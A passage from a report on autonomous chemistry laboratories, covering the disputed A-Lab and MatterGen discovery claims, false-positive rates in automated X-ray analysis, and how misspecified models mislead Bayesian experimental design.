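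where the sums run over all the points on the curve and w gives more weight to the more precise ones. A low R shows that the proposed structures can reproduce the pattern. It doesn't rule out other structures, because a powder pattern compresses a three-dimensional arrangement into a single curve, and different arrangements can give the same curve.

The A-Lab automated both methods. For each target, the group trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds with the same elements. The training data included 200 variations of each pattern to imitate impurities, strained crystals and other imperfections. To get a confidence score, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of certain connections switched off, and counted how many gave the same answer.

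Another program then did the Rietveld refinement. It was trained with rewards for lowering R in as few steps as possible. According to the supplement to Szymanski and colleagues' paper, it was trained on eight patterns from separate samples of one compound and tested on three mixtures of two other compounds. This was narrow training for targets that together contained 33 elements. R is also a proxy, and Leeman and colleagues argue that no value of R can by itself show that a structure is even roughly right. A missing peak and a slightly wrong peak shape can raise R by the same amount, but the missing peak may mean that the whole structure is wrong.

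### Ordered and disordered crystals

Many crystals contain two metals similar enough to swap places. Each metal has its own positions in an ordered crystal, but in a disordered one the two share a set of positions at random, often in proportions that can vary continuously. Chemists call such a mixture a solid solution.

The calculations behind the Materials Project need a definite atom in each position, so the database lists only ordered structures. If chemists know a compound only in its disordered form, the database may still contain an ordered version that appears to be new. A search for compounds missing from the ICSD will tend to pick out these versions.

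A-Lab staff made Mg₃NiO₄ by regrinding and reheating one of the robots' failed samples. In the predicted ordered crystal, layers of magnesium alternate with layers that are half magnesium and half nickel. The layers are 0.210 nanometres apart, so the pattern repeats every 0.420 nanometres, which gives an extra diffraction peak at about 21 degrees. In the disordered crystal, every layer has the same average mix, so reflections from neighbouring layers, which are half a wavelength out of step at that angle, cancel out and the peak disappears.

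The strength of the extra peak depends on how differently the two metals scatter X-rays. An ion's scattering is roughly proportional to its number of electrons, and the height of a peak caused purely by ordering is proportional to the square of the difference in scattering between the two metals.

| Target | Metals that may swap | Electrons per ion | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mg₃NiO₄ | Magnesium and nickel | 10 and 26 | 256 |
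| Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ | Chromium and iron | 21 and 23 | 4 |
| Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ | Tin and antimony | 46 and 46 | 0 |

The extra peak from ordered Mg₃NiO₄ should be easy to see, and the sample didn't have it, so the ordered compound was absent. For the tin and antimony compound, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns, so an ordinary X-ray scan can't show which one the laboratory made, and a longer scan would hardly help.

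Sometimes the evidence lies outside the range the instrument scans. The peak that distinguishes the two versions of MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ is at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10.

### The critique

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined the original 41 compounds plus two that staff finished by hand. In seven of these 43, the target made up less than half of the product. The table shows the problems they found in the other 36. Many compounds had more than one problem, and only one had none.

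| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| A very poor fit, often with strong peaks left unexplained | 18 |
| A structure in the fit that differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, although a disordered version is known | 24 |
| A compound that chemists had already reported | 3 |

The 24 compounds in the third row are the two thirds that Leeman and colleagues consider likely to be known disordered compounds. For some, such as Mg₃NiO₄, the data contradict the predicted ordering. For others, the data can't show whether the compound is ordered. One of these is Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, whose disordered version chemists reported in 1986.

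The pattern for Mg₃NiO₄ can also be used to estimate the sample's composition. The repeating unit shrinks steadily as nickel content rises, from 0.4214 nanometres in pure magnesium oxide to 0.4172 in pure nickel oxide. The sample's value of 0.4203 corresponds to about one nickel atom for every three of magnesium, which matches the recipe. The laboratory had made the right composition, but the product was an ordinary member of a family of mixtures that chemists have studied for years.

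The analysis of Ba₂ZrSnO₆ failed in a more basic way, because the published fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with two unreacted starting materials and two known compounds. The known compound closest to the target made up only 21 per cent of the sample.

Leeman and colleagues refitted only some of the samples, and they didn't have the raw data, so they reconstructed it from published graphs. They don't claim that their fits are definitive, and they stress that the ordered compounds might exist and that a different recipe might produce them. They argue that someone who claims a new material should show that it explains the pattern better than known materials do, whereas the original analysis looked mainly for confirmation.

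The critics agreed that three compounds did match their predictions, but other researchers had reported all three by the time the A-Lab paper came out. The A-Lab group deserves more credit for one of them, CaFe₂P₂O₉, because the paper reporting it as a newly found natural mineral appeared only after the group had submitted its manuscript, according to the supplement.

### The correction

Nature published a correction in January 2026, almost two years after the critique. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) say that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The group also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the software's training data by mistake, leaving 57 targets and 40 reported successes. People then reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand,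 and reviewers checked their work. The reanalysis supported 36 of the 40 successes and left four inconclusive, so the success rate was 63 per cent of the 57 targets.

The correction answers the complaint about poor fits fairly well. In the reanalysis, the group checked whether known compounds could explain each pattern, and the corrected paper reports that none of the 36 could be fitted satisfactorily without the target. The correction also resolves the dispute over novelty, mostly by dropping the claim. It calls the original wording "subject to misinterpretation", which is generous, since most readers would take "novel materials" to mean materials that nobody had made before.

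The correction doesn't refute the point about disorder. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it forms either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, so Mg₃NiO₄ qualifies, whereas Leeman and colleagues consider it a known solid solution. The two groups can agree on what the laboratory made and still disagree about whether it succeeded. Leeman and colleagues have a good reason for their stricter standard, because ordering can change how a material conducts electricity, responds to magnets or speeds up reactions, and people usually want a new material for properties like these.

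Neither side emphasises the supplement's table of earlier literature, in which 44 of the 57 targets have a published report of the same or a related compound and 13 have none.

| Earlier report of the same or a related compound | Targets | Made by the robots or staff, including inconclusive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 44 | 38 |
| No | 13 | 4 |

Leeman and colleagues had disputed the evidence for all four in the bottom row, although the later reanalysis may support some of them. An innocent explanation for the pattern is that the software adapts recipes from the literature, which the A-Lab group found worked best for targets similar to known materials. The 63 per cent success rate is therefore little evidence of how the A-Lab would do with compounds unlike anything chemists have made.

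The correction also leaves open how well the software can evaluate its own results. Finding that 36 of 40 reported successes were right is encouraging, but people did the reanalysis after the campaign had ended. The figure also doesn't measure how often the software failed to detect a target that was there.

### The same problem in MatterGen

MatterGen is a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures with requested properties. In January 2025, Zeni and colleagues reported in Nature that it had predicted a new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, TaCr₂O₆, and that they had made a disordered version of it. In April 2026, the crystallographer Juelsholt found that the structure had been known for more than fifty years (*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*).

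The known compound, TaCrO₄, has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. Chemists first reported it in 1971 and worked out its structure in 1972. The published descriptions of the two structures look different because they place the oxygen atoms at different coordinates, but rotating one structure by 90 degrees makes them match to within the measurement error. The check that Zeni and colleagues used to decide whether MatterGen's predictions were new failed to connect the two, even though the old structure was in the reference data. The training data also contained three ordered versions of the old structure.

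Juelsholt then refitted the published X-ray data. The original fit had assumed that the atoms in the crystal don't vibrate, which is physically impossible. Vibration weakens the peaks, so a fit that leaves it out has to weaken them some other way, for example by replacing heavy tantalum with lighter chromium. With realistic vibration, the share of chromium among the metal atoms fell from 67 to 57 per cent, closer to the known compound's 50 per cent than to the target. The estimated chromium oxide impurity rose from 2 to 10 per cent of the sample's weight. Juelsholt warns that these numbers may also be inaccurate, because the fit had to correct for an instrument whose details Zeni and colleagues hadn't described, and suggests measuring the sample again.

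Nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆ before, but Juelsholt argues that a new composition within a known solid solution matters only if it has unusually useful properties. MatterGen generated the material to have a high bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, but the sample's was 169 gigapascals, below the known compound's 181.

This one compound doesn't show that most of MatterGen's predictions had already been reported. Among the other published predictions, Juelsholt found no previously reported compounds except some iron oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had themselves described as probably disordered versions of a common structure. Juelsholt did not contact them before publishing, but he praises them for releasing their model and data, which made the refit possible.

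### When most samples don't contain the target

A classifier can be fairly accurate and still produce many false discoveries. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 samples, of which 100 contain the target. Its software finds 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 900, so half of the 180 successes it reports are false.

In general, if b is the share of samples that contain the target, s the share of those that the software finds, and f the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, then

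share of positives that are correct = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

The table keeps the software the same and changes only how common the target is.

| Samples containing the target | Correct positives per 1,000 samples | False positives per 1,000 samples | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |

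The A-Lab reported that about 30 per cent of its recipes produced their target. If its next targets were less like known compounds, fewer recipes would work, and a larger share of the reported successes would be false even if the software stayed as accurate.

Stopping at the first success makes this worse. Suppose a target is impossible to make and the laboratory tries six recipes for it. If each failed recipe has an independent 10 per cent chance of looking like a success, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent. The laboratory never retests that result, but it keeps working on targets that it has wrongly marked as failures.

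False results can also affect which experiments a system runs later. The A-Lab's software keeps a list of the reactions it has observed, uses it to predict the outcomes of some recipes, and skips those recipes. The list in the supplement has 88 reactions, including ones that form KMn₃O₆ and Ba₂ZrSnO₆, two compounds whose identification Leeman and colleagues dispute.

### A second technique

The obvious remedy is to check each positive with another instrument. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent, it passes 81 of the 90 correct positives and 9 of the 90 false ones. Only a tenth of the remaining positives are then false, but the second test also rejects nine correct ones.

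The improvement is much smaller if both tests have the same weakness. Suppose 60 of the 90 false positives are disordered lookalikes that the second test can't distinguish from the target either. It passes all 60, along with 3 of the other 30, so 44 per cent of the remaining positives are false.

So the second technique must distinguish the target from the most likely alternative. Measuring which elements a sample contains is a standard requirement for new compounds, but it can't detect ordering, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements. It can also mislead when the sample is a mixture. If Juelsholt's refit is right, chromium made up only 57 per cent of the metal atoms in the main compound of the MatterGen sample, but a chromium oxide impurity raised the figure for the whole sample to about 64 per cent. An accurate measurement of the whole sample would therefore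 have seemed to confirm the target's 67 per cent. An electron microscope that maps the elements grain by grain could have distinguished the main compound from the impurity.

Neutrons can help detect ordering because they scatter off atomic nuclei and can distinguish some metals that look alike in X-ray data. But they require a reactor or an accelerator, so no laboratory could use them in every round. Leeman and colleagues suggest single-crystal X-ray diffraction, which gives much more information than a powder pattern, but someone first has to grow a suitable crystal. Szymanski and colleagues propose adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to the A-Lab, which would be more useful for spotting impurities than for detecting order.

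### Modelling disorder

A better model could catch many lookalikes before anyone makes a sample, but the number of possible arrangements makes this difficult. If two metals share 16 positions equally, there are 12,870 ways to place them, and with 24 positions there are about 2.7 million. Many of these are equivalent by symmetry, but calculating the energies of the distinct ones still takes a lot of computation. Researchers have been developing shortcuts since at least the 1950s, including averaged "virtual" atoms and small arrangements chosen to resemble a random mixture. Juelsholt thinks machine learning is a promising way to reduce the computation needed.

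Analysing a finished sample is much easier. Rietveld software already lets two metals share a position in any proportion, so a laboratory could automatically fit the disordered version of every target alongside the ordered one. It could also list in advance the peaks that would distinguish them. These steps would have flagged Mg₃NiO₄ at once and shown that MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ needed a scan starting below 10 degrees.

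When the A-Lab group suspected that disorder had caused a poor fit, it fitted disordered versions of the target and used them to confirm that the target was there. The same fits could also have prompted someone to check whether chemists already knew the disordered compound.

### Confidence scores and referral

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the results given a score of 80 per cent are right. The A-Lab's score measured how many versions of a network agreed. These versions shared the same training data, so they could all give the same wrong answer. The group had also given the system no earlier experimental reports of its targets, so the candidates may not have included the known disordered version that best explained the pattern.

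Calibration needs test samples whose contents are known from other evidence, including difficult cases. A laboratory could make known disordered compounds and count how often its software reports the ordered versions instead. Scores calibrated on easy samples, or on samples where the target is more common, will be too high when the samples are harder or the target is rarer. The software should also be able to report that a pattern fits two structures equally well, because calibration can't supply information that the measurement doesn't contain.

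A laboratory could then refer doubtful cases to people. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to analyse every sample. But the A-Lab claimed 41 discoveries in 17 days, or fewer than three a day. One or two specialists could have checked all of them before publication, even if each analysis took several hours.

Referring only the doubtful cases to people wouldn't have been enough. The A-Lab already sent poor fits for manual analysis, but a disordered lookalike can fit very well, so it isn't referred. Random checks of confident results are a useful addition. If one positive in ten is false, checking 22 at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false positive.

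Human checking isn't always reliable either. Both the A-Lab and MatterGen papers passed peer review at Nature, and Juelsholt says reviewers should have caught the motionless atoms. Outside crystallographers later found the problems using the patterns and structure files that both groups had published.

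## When the model that chooses experiments is wrong

Unlike the errors at the A-Lab and in MatterGen, some mistakes leave no evidence to reanalyse, because the software never runs the experiment that would expose them. This can happen when the model that chooses experiments is too simple for the process it describes.

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters describes the process that produces the data. For example, Adam's model of yeast left out control by kinases. Fitting a model to more data can correct a wrong parameter value, but it cannot add a missing mechanism.

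In ordinary data analysis, a wrong model leads to wrong conclusions, but someone else can fit a better model to the same data. This is harder in a closed loop because, as Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, the software uses its model both to select the data and to draw conclusions from them. The data then reflect the model's assumptions and may lack the information needed to fit a better model.

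### A straight line through a curve

Suppose a laboratory can vary one setting, x, from −1 to 1, and wants to predict the response across the whole range. Its software assumes a straight line, response = a + bx. The most informative design for fitting a line puts half the tests at each end, because a slope is easiest to measure between points that are far apart.

The true response is 1 − x², which is 0 at both ends and 1 at the centre. After 20 tests with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the fitted line is flat at about 0. Its standard error at the centre is 0.1/√20, or about 0.022, so the software would report that the response there is almost certainly between −0.05 and 0.05. The true value of 1 is about 45 standard errors from the fitted line.

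Nothing in the data looks wrong. The ten results at each end scatter around the line as the noise assumption predicts, and every curve that passes through the same two end points fits equally well. A laboratory looking for the highest response would conclude that x makes no difference and miss the best setting.

The table compares this design with two others that use the same number of tests. It leaves out the effect of noise on the fitted line.

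| Where the 20 tests go | Height of the fitted line | Mean squared error across the range | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at each end | 0 | 0.53 | 0.022 |
| 9 at each end and 2 at the centre | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.024 |
| At random across the range | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.039 |

The design that estimates the slope most precisely gives the worst predictions. Choosing tests at random cuts the mean squared error to a sixth, even though the software still fits a straight line, which can't describe the peak.

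A Gaussian process is less rigid than a straight line. Suppose the software uses the kernel from the start of the report, with a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a length scale of 3, and has run one test at each end. It predicts 0 at the centre with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so it is also badly overconfident. But its uncertainty is slightly higher at the centre than at the ends, so a loop that picks the most uncertain setting tests the centre next and finds the peak.

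### Why more data doesn't help

Collecting more data under the wrong model reduces the reported uncertainty but doesn't correct the error. With 2,000 tests at the two ends, the standard error at the centre would fall to 0.002, but the estimate would still be 0.

The theory behind this uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution, q, describes data from another, p:

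D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) )

The sum runs over the possible results y, and the divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) cite a 1966 result by Berk on what happens when the model is wrong. With randomly sampled data, Bayesian updating settles on the version of the model with the smallest average divergence from the truth.

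For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared difference between their means, divided by 2σ². The closest line in the example is therefore the one with the smallest average squared error, and that average depends on where the tests are. If the tests cover the whole range evenly, the closest line is flat at 0.67. If they are all at the two ends, the only settings the loop chooses, the closest line is flat at 0 and matches the truth exactly at both, so the loop's model looks perfect on the tests it has chosen.

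### Information that the model can't value

Software calculates expected information gain as if the model were true. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, explain that the formula uses the model both to calculate the probability of each result and to determine how much that result would change the estimates.

For a straight line with normal noise, one more test at x has an expected gain of

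½ log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits

where v is the variance of the line's estimated height at x. After the 20 tests, v is σ²/20 at the centre and σ²/10 at either end. That makes the expected gain 0.035 bits at the centre and 0.069 bits at an end. The formula gives the test that would overturn the model half the value of one that would teach the laboratory almost nothing.

This formula doesn't use the measured results, so the software could list every test in order before running any of them, and no result at the ends could make it test the centre.

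Sloman and colleagues simulated this kind of problem 1,000 times, with 100 tests in each run. The true relationship was a quadratic curve. When the software fitted a quadratic or a cubic, choosing tests by expected information gain reduced the prediction error faster than random sampling, and both methods ended up equally accurate. When it fitted a straight line, tests chosen by expected information gain led to worse predictions than random ones. The gap grew as the true relationship differed more from the fitted model.

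The same pattern appeared in simulated choices between gambles. The software assumed that people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, but the simulated people followed a more realistic theory in which people distort those probabilities. Adaptive questions again did worse than random ones. This is a serious concern for studies that use adaptive questions to estimate a scientifically meaningful quantity, such as a person's appetite for risk, though all of the evidence comes from simulations.

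Tang and colleagues split the prediction error of a misspecified model into parts, which helps to show how much of the damage comes from the loop's choice of data. If f is the truth, g the best version of the model and h the version that the loop has learned, then at each setting

(h − f)² = (g − f)² + (h − g)² + 2(g − f)(h − g)

The first term on the right is the error that the model can't avoid. The second comes from learning the wrong version of the model, and the third depends on whether the two errors add up or partly cancel. In the straight-line example, g is 0.67 and h is 0. Averaged across the range, the first term is 0.09, the second 0.44 and the third 0, so five-sixths of the error comes from where the loop collected its data and the rest from the straight line itself.

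### An error that doesn't shrink

Most laboratory loops search for a good result instead of trying to predict the whole response. Theorists judge such searches by regret, the gap between the best possible result and the result of each experiment, and add it up over a campaign of T experiments.

If the surrogate's assumptions are right, the average regret per experiment falls towards zero for common kernels. In *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) work out what happens if the best function the surrogate can represent still differs from the truth by up to ε. With a version of the upper confidence bound that allows for this error, the average regret is at most of the order of

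(B√γ + γ)/√T + ε√γ

B limits how complicated a function the surrogate can represent, and γ is the most information that T experiments could provide about such a function. The first term shrinks as the campaign gets longer, provided γ grows slowly enough, but the second doesn't. Bogunovic and Krause also prove that every algorithm has an average regret of at least the order of ε on some problems. If a surrogate can match the true yield only to within two percentage points, the loop may keep falling short of the best yield by an amount of that order, however many experiments it runs.

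These are worst-case results that leave out constant factors, so they don't predict how well a particular campaign will do. A laboratory can also make ε smaller by using a more flexible surrogate. With many common kernels, a large enough B lets the surrogate come as close as you like to any continuous function. But a larger B increases the first term, so the loop needs more experiments. A laboratory that can run only 25 experiments may do better with a simple model that is slightly wrong.

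The standard upper confidence bound can fail under misspecification because its margin for uncertainty assumes that the surrogate is right. Bogunovic and Krause widen the margin by adding ε√t/√λ to the multiplier β at experiment t, where ε is the size of the misspecification and λ is the noise variance that the surrogate assumes. If ε is 0.1 and λ is 1, on a scale where the prior standard deviation is 1, this adds 1 to the multiplier by the 100th experiment. Someone has to know ε to apply this correction.

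Their second algorithm doesn't need to know ε. It works in phases, each twice as long as the last, and within a phase it tests the most uncertain settings without looking at the results. At the end of the phase it discards settings that appear unable to compete with the best, then starts again with a fresh model. Apart from logarithmic factors, it has the same guarantee as the version that knows ε. Because it collects each batch of data for coverage, promising early results are less likely to confine it to a small part of the search space.

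Regret is also limited because it compares the loop's result only with the best one in its search space. If the search space leaves out the right ingredient, a loop can have zero regret and still produce a poor material.

### How laboratory models go wrong

The usual assumptions of Bayesian optimisation can be wrong in ways less obvious than fitting a straight line to a peak. The survey *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* describes several. For example, instruments drift, reagents age and room conditions change, so the same experiment can give different results in March and May.

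A standard surrogate model has no variable for time, so it attributes drift to the variables it does have. Suppose an ageing reagent lowers the yield by 0.1 percentage points with every run, and the loop does runs 1 to 20 near 80 °C and runs 21 to 40 near 90 °C. The reagent is on average 20 runs older in the second group, so 90 °C looks two points worse than it is. Extra runs in the same order would increase the false difference. A chemist who planned all 40 runs in advance could randomise the order, but a loop can't do this fully because each choice depends on earlier results. It could instead repeat one reference experiment every ten runs. A fall of about three points between the first repeat and the fourth would reveal the drift.

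Noise can also vary between conditions, but many surrogates assume it is constant. For example, 50 settings might all have the same true yield, with half giving results with a standard deviation of 1 point and half with a standard deviation of 5. After one test of each, the highest reading almost certainly comes from the noisier half, and on average it is about 10 points too high. A surrogate that assumes a standard deviation of 1 throughout would treat this reading as a real peak and direct the loop there. A few repeats may correct the error, but a campaign limited to a small number of experiments could use many of them on false peaks.

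Failed runs cause a different problem if the laboratory leaves them out of the data. In soft materials, for example, a mixture may turn into a gel that the instrument can't measure. Suppose recipe A always yields 60 per cent, while recipe B yields 80 per cent when it works but gels half the time. Recipe B looks better if the data contain only successful runs, although its average over all runs is 40 per cent.

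A surrogate's uncertainty falls only near settings in its data. If the data omit a failed run, the surrogate doesn't change, and the software may get stuck proposing the same run again. The usual solution is a second model that estimates the chance of failure at each setting. The survey recommends using failed runs to learn the boundaries between settings that work and settings that fail, which can substantially reduce the number of wasted runs.

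Missing variables are harder to deal with. The properties of a soft material often depend on its history, such as the order of mixing or how long it rested. Suppose adding the salt first gives a strength of 70 and adding the polymer first gives 50. A surrogate model fitted only to composition would treat both as the same recipe, with an average strength of 60 and a lot of noise. A chemist who noticed that the order mattered could add the salt first and get 70 every time.

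Bayesian optimisation sometimes encourages researchers to leave variables out. Torresi and Friederich note that the standard form needs a fixed workflow and a clear set of variables, so researchers often have to simplify real experiments to fit it. The limits of the search can also exclude the best answer. A yield that is still rising at the edge of the allowed range suggests that the limits are too narrow, but there is no similar sign when a solvent or catalyst is missing. An agent that can request new ingredients, as GPT-5 did in the protein campaign, can help enlarge the search space.

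### Tests that the model wouldn't choose

The least demanding protection is to run a few experiments that the acquisition function wouldn't select. In the straight-line example, moving two of the 20 tests from the ends to the centre increases the standard error of the slope by only about 5 per cent. Even a single random test has an 84 per cent chance of landing where the true curve is at least three noise standard deviations from the line.

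These tests help only if the software checks whether the model fits them. A standard check compares two estimates of error. Repeated tests at the same setting show how much results vary through noise alone, and the distance between the average result at each setting and the model's prediction shows how much the model misses. With n tests at m different settings and a model with p parameters, the comparison is

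F = [misfit/(m − p)] / [variation between repeats/(n − m)]

where both quantities are sums of squares. For a straight line, p is 2. If all the tests are at the two ends, m is also 2 and the calculation is impossible, because a line can always pass through two averages. With two tests at the centre, m is 3 and F comes to about 180. If the line were right, F would exceed 4.5 only about one time in 20.

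Sloman and colleagues recommend both exploratory and formal tests for misspecification. Building the same checks into most laboratory software would take little work.

Random tests are much less effective when the model's mistake affects only a small part of a large search space. If that part covers 1 per cent of the space, 20 random tests have an 18 per cent chance of hitting it, and it takes about 300 tests to raise the chance to 95 per cent. A failed check also doesn't show what is missing from the model. A result at the centre of the range can show that a straight-line model is wrong, but a person or a program still has to suggest a curve.

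### More than one model

Software can keep several candidate models and update the probability of each as results come in. If the candidates are a straight line and a curve, a single reading of 1 at the centre would make the curve almost certain, even if its starting probability was one in a million.

The loop still has to run a test that separates the two models. If the curve starts with a probability of 10 per cent, the loop soon runs one at the centre, where the expected information gain is high. If the curve starts at one in a million, finding out which model is right could gain at most about 0.00002 bits, and the loop would run tens of thousands more tests at the ends before trying the centre. Averaging over models therefore works only if people give the alternatives a reasonable starting probability.

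Averaging over candidate models also works only if one of them is close to the truth. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) note that many robust design methods assume the true model belongs to a known set. Averaging over a thousand metabolic models wouldn't have helped Adam if none of them included kinases.

### Robust design rules

Other methods keep a single model but trust it less. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the design of an experiment as a game against an opponent who can alter the process that produces the data, within a fixed limit. The best response is to weaken the effect of each result on the estimates:

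updated probability ∝ prior probability × (probability of the data)^α

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, while α = 0.5 makes each result count about half as much. The value of α also changes which experiments the software ranks highest.

In a simulated comparison of two groups whose results varied more than the model assumed, the best robust design reduced the typical error from 0.106 to 0.071. In a straight-line problem where the noise produced more extreme values than the model assumed, the error fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. The best value of α differed between the two problems, and the experimenter has to choose it before seeing any data, a choice Abdulsamad and colleagues call subjective. In the two-group problem, the designs with the smallest errors put all 100 subjects in one group, so the estimate for the other group came entirely from the prior.

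A lower α wouldn't fix the problem in the straight-line example. For a line with normal noise, it has the same effect as assuming a larger noise variance. The loop would still run every test at the ends, and with α = 0.5 the true value at the centre would still be more than 30 standard errors from the prediction. Sloman and colleagues found that assuming ten times as much noise removed the disadvantage of adaptive tests in their simulations, but the improvement came almost entirely from less confident predictions rather than better choices of where to test.

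Barlas and colleagues deal with corrupted readings and wrong assumptions about noise by using a robust method, which gives less weight to results that are far from what the model predicts. In one of their examples, software has to locate two objects from the strength of their signals. When some readings were corrupt, the standard method explored poorly and found neither object, while the robust method found both.

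That is sensible if the surprising result is a mistake, but harmful if it is a discovery, such as Dan Shechtman's strange diffraction pattern, which would also have looked like an outlier. Under one choice of weights that Barlas and colleagues cite, a reading of 1 at the centre of the straight-line example would have only about 1 per cent of the influence of an expected result, so the software would discount the one test that exposes its error. Repeating the test is better, because a random fault is unlikely to give the same reading twice, whereas a real peak will.

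Tang and colleagues' method looks for places where the model may be wrong. It trains a second predictor that fits the existing data but gives different predictions from the first, and then favours experimental settings where the two differ. It also favours tests with high expected information gain and tests that resemble the conditions in which people will use the predictions. In three simulated problems, including one about when to take blood samples after a drug dose, this combination gave the lowest errors. It comes closer than the other robust rules to solving the straight-line problem, but someone has to specify the conditions of use and tune several of the method's parameters. It has not yet been shown to work in a physical laboratory.

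### Supplying the missing physics

An agent that could identify which variable or mechanism is missing from its model would be more useful than one that only relied on the model less. The closest test of this is a simulated battery-design problem in *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2026). The software had two battery simulations, a simple one that took little compute and a more accurate one that took much more. The simple simulation leaves out important effects of how ions move through the electrolyte, and its ranking of designs had almost no correlation with the accurate ranking.

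An expert described the missing physics in plain language and listed the conditions that make it matter more, such as thick electrodes, high currents and low temperatures. A language model then compared designs in pairs and picked the one that needed the larger correction, or gave no answer. Software turned 13 usable comparisons into a correction for the whole search space, and results from the accurate simulation set the correction's size and direction.

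After one round of the search, 80 per cent of runs with this method had reached an energy density of 850 watt-hours per litre, compared with 10 to 15 per cent for the other methods. The total shortfall over the search was 61 per cent smaller than with the usual combination of the two simulations. The gain was in speed, since both methods reached about the same final result.

With the usual method, a misspecified model also distorted a parameter that has a physical meaning. The parameter scales the fast simulation's output to match the accurate one's, and its correct value was about 0.77. Without the expert's description, the estimate fell from 0.72 to 0.55 as data came in, because the software adjusted it to compensate for the missing physics. With the description, the estimate stayed at about 0.76.

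Han and colleagues then varied both the description and the language model. The full description reduced the shortfall by 24 to 61 per cent, depending on the model. A vague but accurate description and a deliberately false one each made it about 20 per cent larger than with no description. Only one of these eight poor results was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the vague description is more worrying than the false one, because a busy expert could easily write it.

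The language models interpreted the physics but didn't discover it. In the condition without any description, Han and colleagues also hid the names of the variables, and all four models abstained every time. Abstaining was right because the question contained no information, but it doesn't show what the models could have contributed from their own knowledge of batteries. With the vague description, the models did know the subject, and their poor results suggest that they didn't reliably fill in what the description left out.

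### When expert advice makes the search worse

Researchers have tested several other ways to add expert knowledge to Bayesian optimisation. In *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022), simulated experts were 50 to 90 per cent accurate, and the more accurate ones sped up the search more. *HypBO* (2023) lets experts suggest promising regions, evaluates each suggestion and uses the ones that help. It doesn't treat the suggestions as hard limits, because these can restrict the search too much.

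Accurate advice can also cause trouble if it makes the model more complicated. Weichert, Ernis and colleagues (2025), in *When Less is More*, tried to design a plastic from new polypropylene, recycled plastic, a filler and an additive that makes the product tougher. The plastic had to be stiff and tough enough for food packaging, and to flow at close to 10 grams per ten minutes when melted. Engineers ran 25 experiments in three batches. Two experiments met the stiffness and toughness requirements, and the better one had a flow rate of 6.65.

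The researchers gave the optimiser data from earlier experiments and information from the materials' data sheets. This increased the number of variables from four to 11, but there were only 50 earlier experiments to train it on. The first search failed because the software found no recipe that it predicted would meet both requirements. None of the earlier experiments had met both. Two attempts to relax or reorder the goals each produced only one recipe that was tough enough.

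The seven extra variables described the raw materials, which stayed the same throughout the search, so the optimiser couldn't change them. When Weichert and colleagues removed these variables and started from ten random recipes, the search found ten new recipes that met the requirements, five times as many as the engineers found. But its best flow rate, 6.13, was further from the target than the engineers' 6.65.

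The optimiser's recipes were tested only on a computer, using a statistical model fitted to the engineers' 25 experiments. The model's typical error in the flow rate was about 4, far larger than the difference between 6.13 and 6.65. Weichert and colleagues also changed this model before the successful search, so the improvement didn't come only from removing the variables. The case is a good warning about adding features to a small dataset, but it is weak evidence that the optimiser beat the engineers.

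Experts seem to help most at the beginning. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) had engineers and Bayesian optimisers compete in a virtual game about making computer chips, and the engineers excelled in the early stages. This fits the contest in which chemists led an optimiser over the first five experiments and then fell behind. An expert starts with a rough idea of the whole process, which can make up for a surrogate that has almost no data.

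Yu and colleagues suggest letting experts reject the software's proposals or choose from a batch of them, since much of what experts know is hard to put into a model. This keeps people involved throughout the campaign, but they may reject an odd-looking experiment that would have exposed a mistake in the model, especially if they share its assumptions.

*Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) describes a hypothesis that experts slow down later on because they change only one or two variables at a time. Suppose a new catalyst and a new solvent each leave the yield at 50 per cent when used alone, but raise it to 60 per cent together. A chemist who tries each change separately would drop both, and so would a loop whose surrogate only adds up the variables' separate effects.

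## Whether AI agents can interpret results

A closed-loop system can run the experiment that would expose its mistake and still misinterpret the result. Suppose a reaction that usually yields 80 per cent gives 5 per cent with a new catalyst. The catalyst may be poor, the pipette may have missed the vial, or the catalyst may work so fast that the product has already broken down. Interpreting the result means deciding which of these explanations it supports, whether to doubt the measurement, and what conclusions it justifies.

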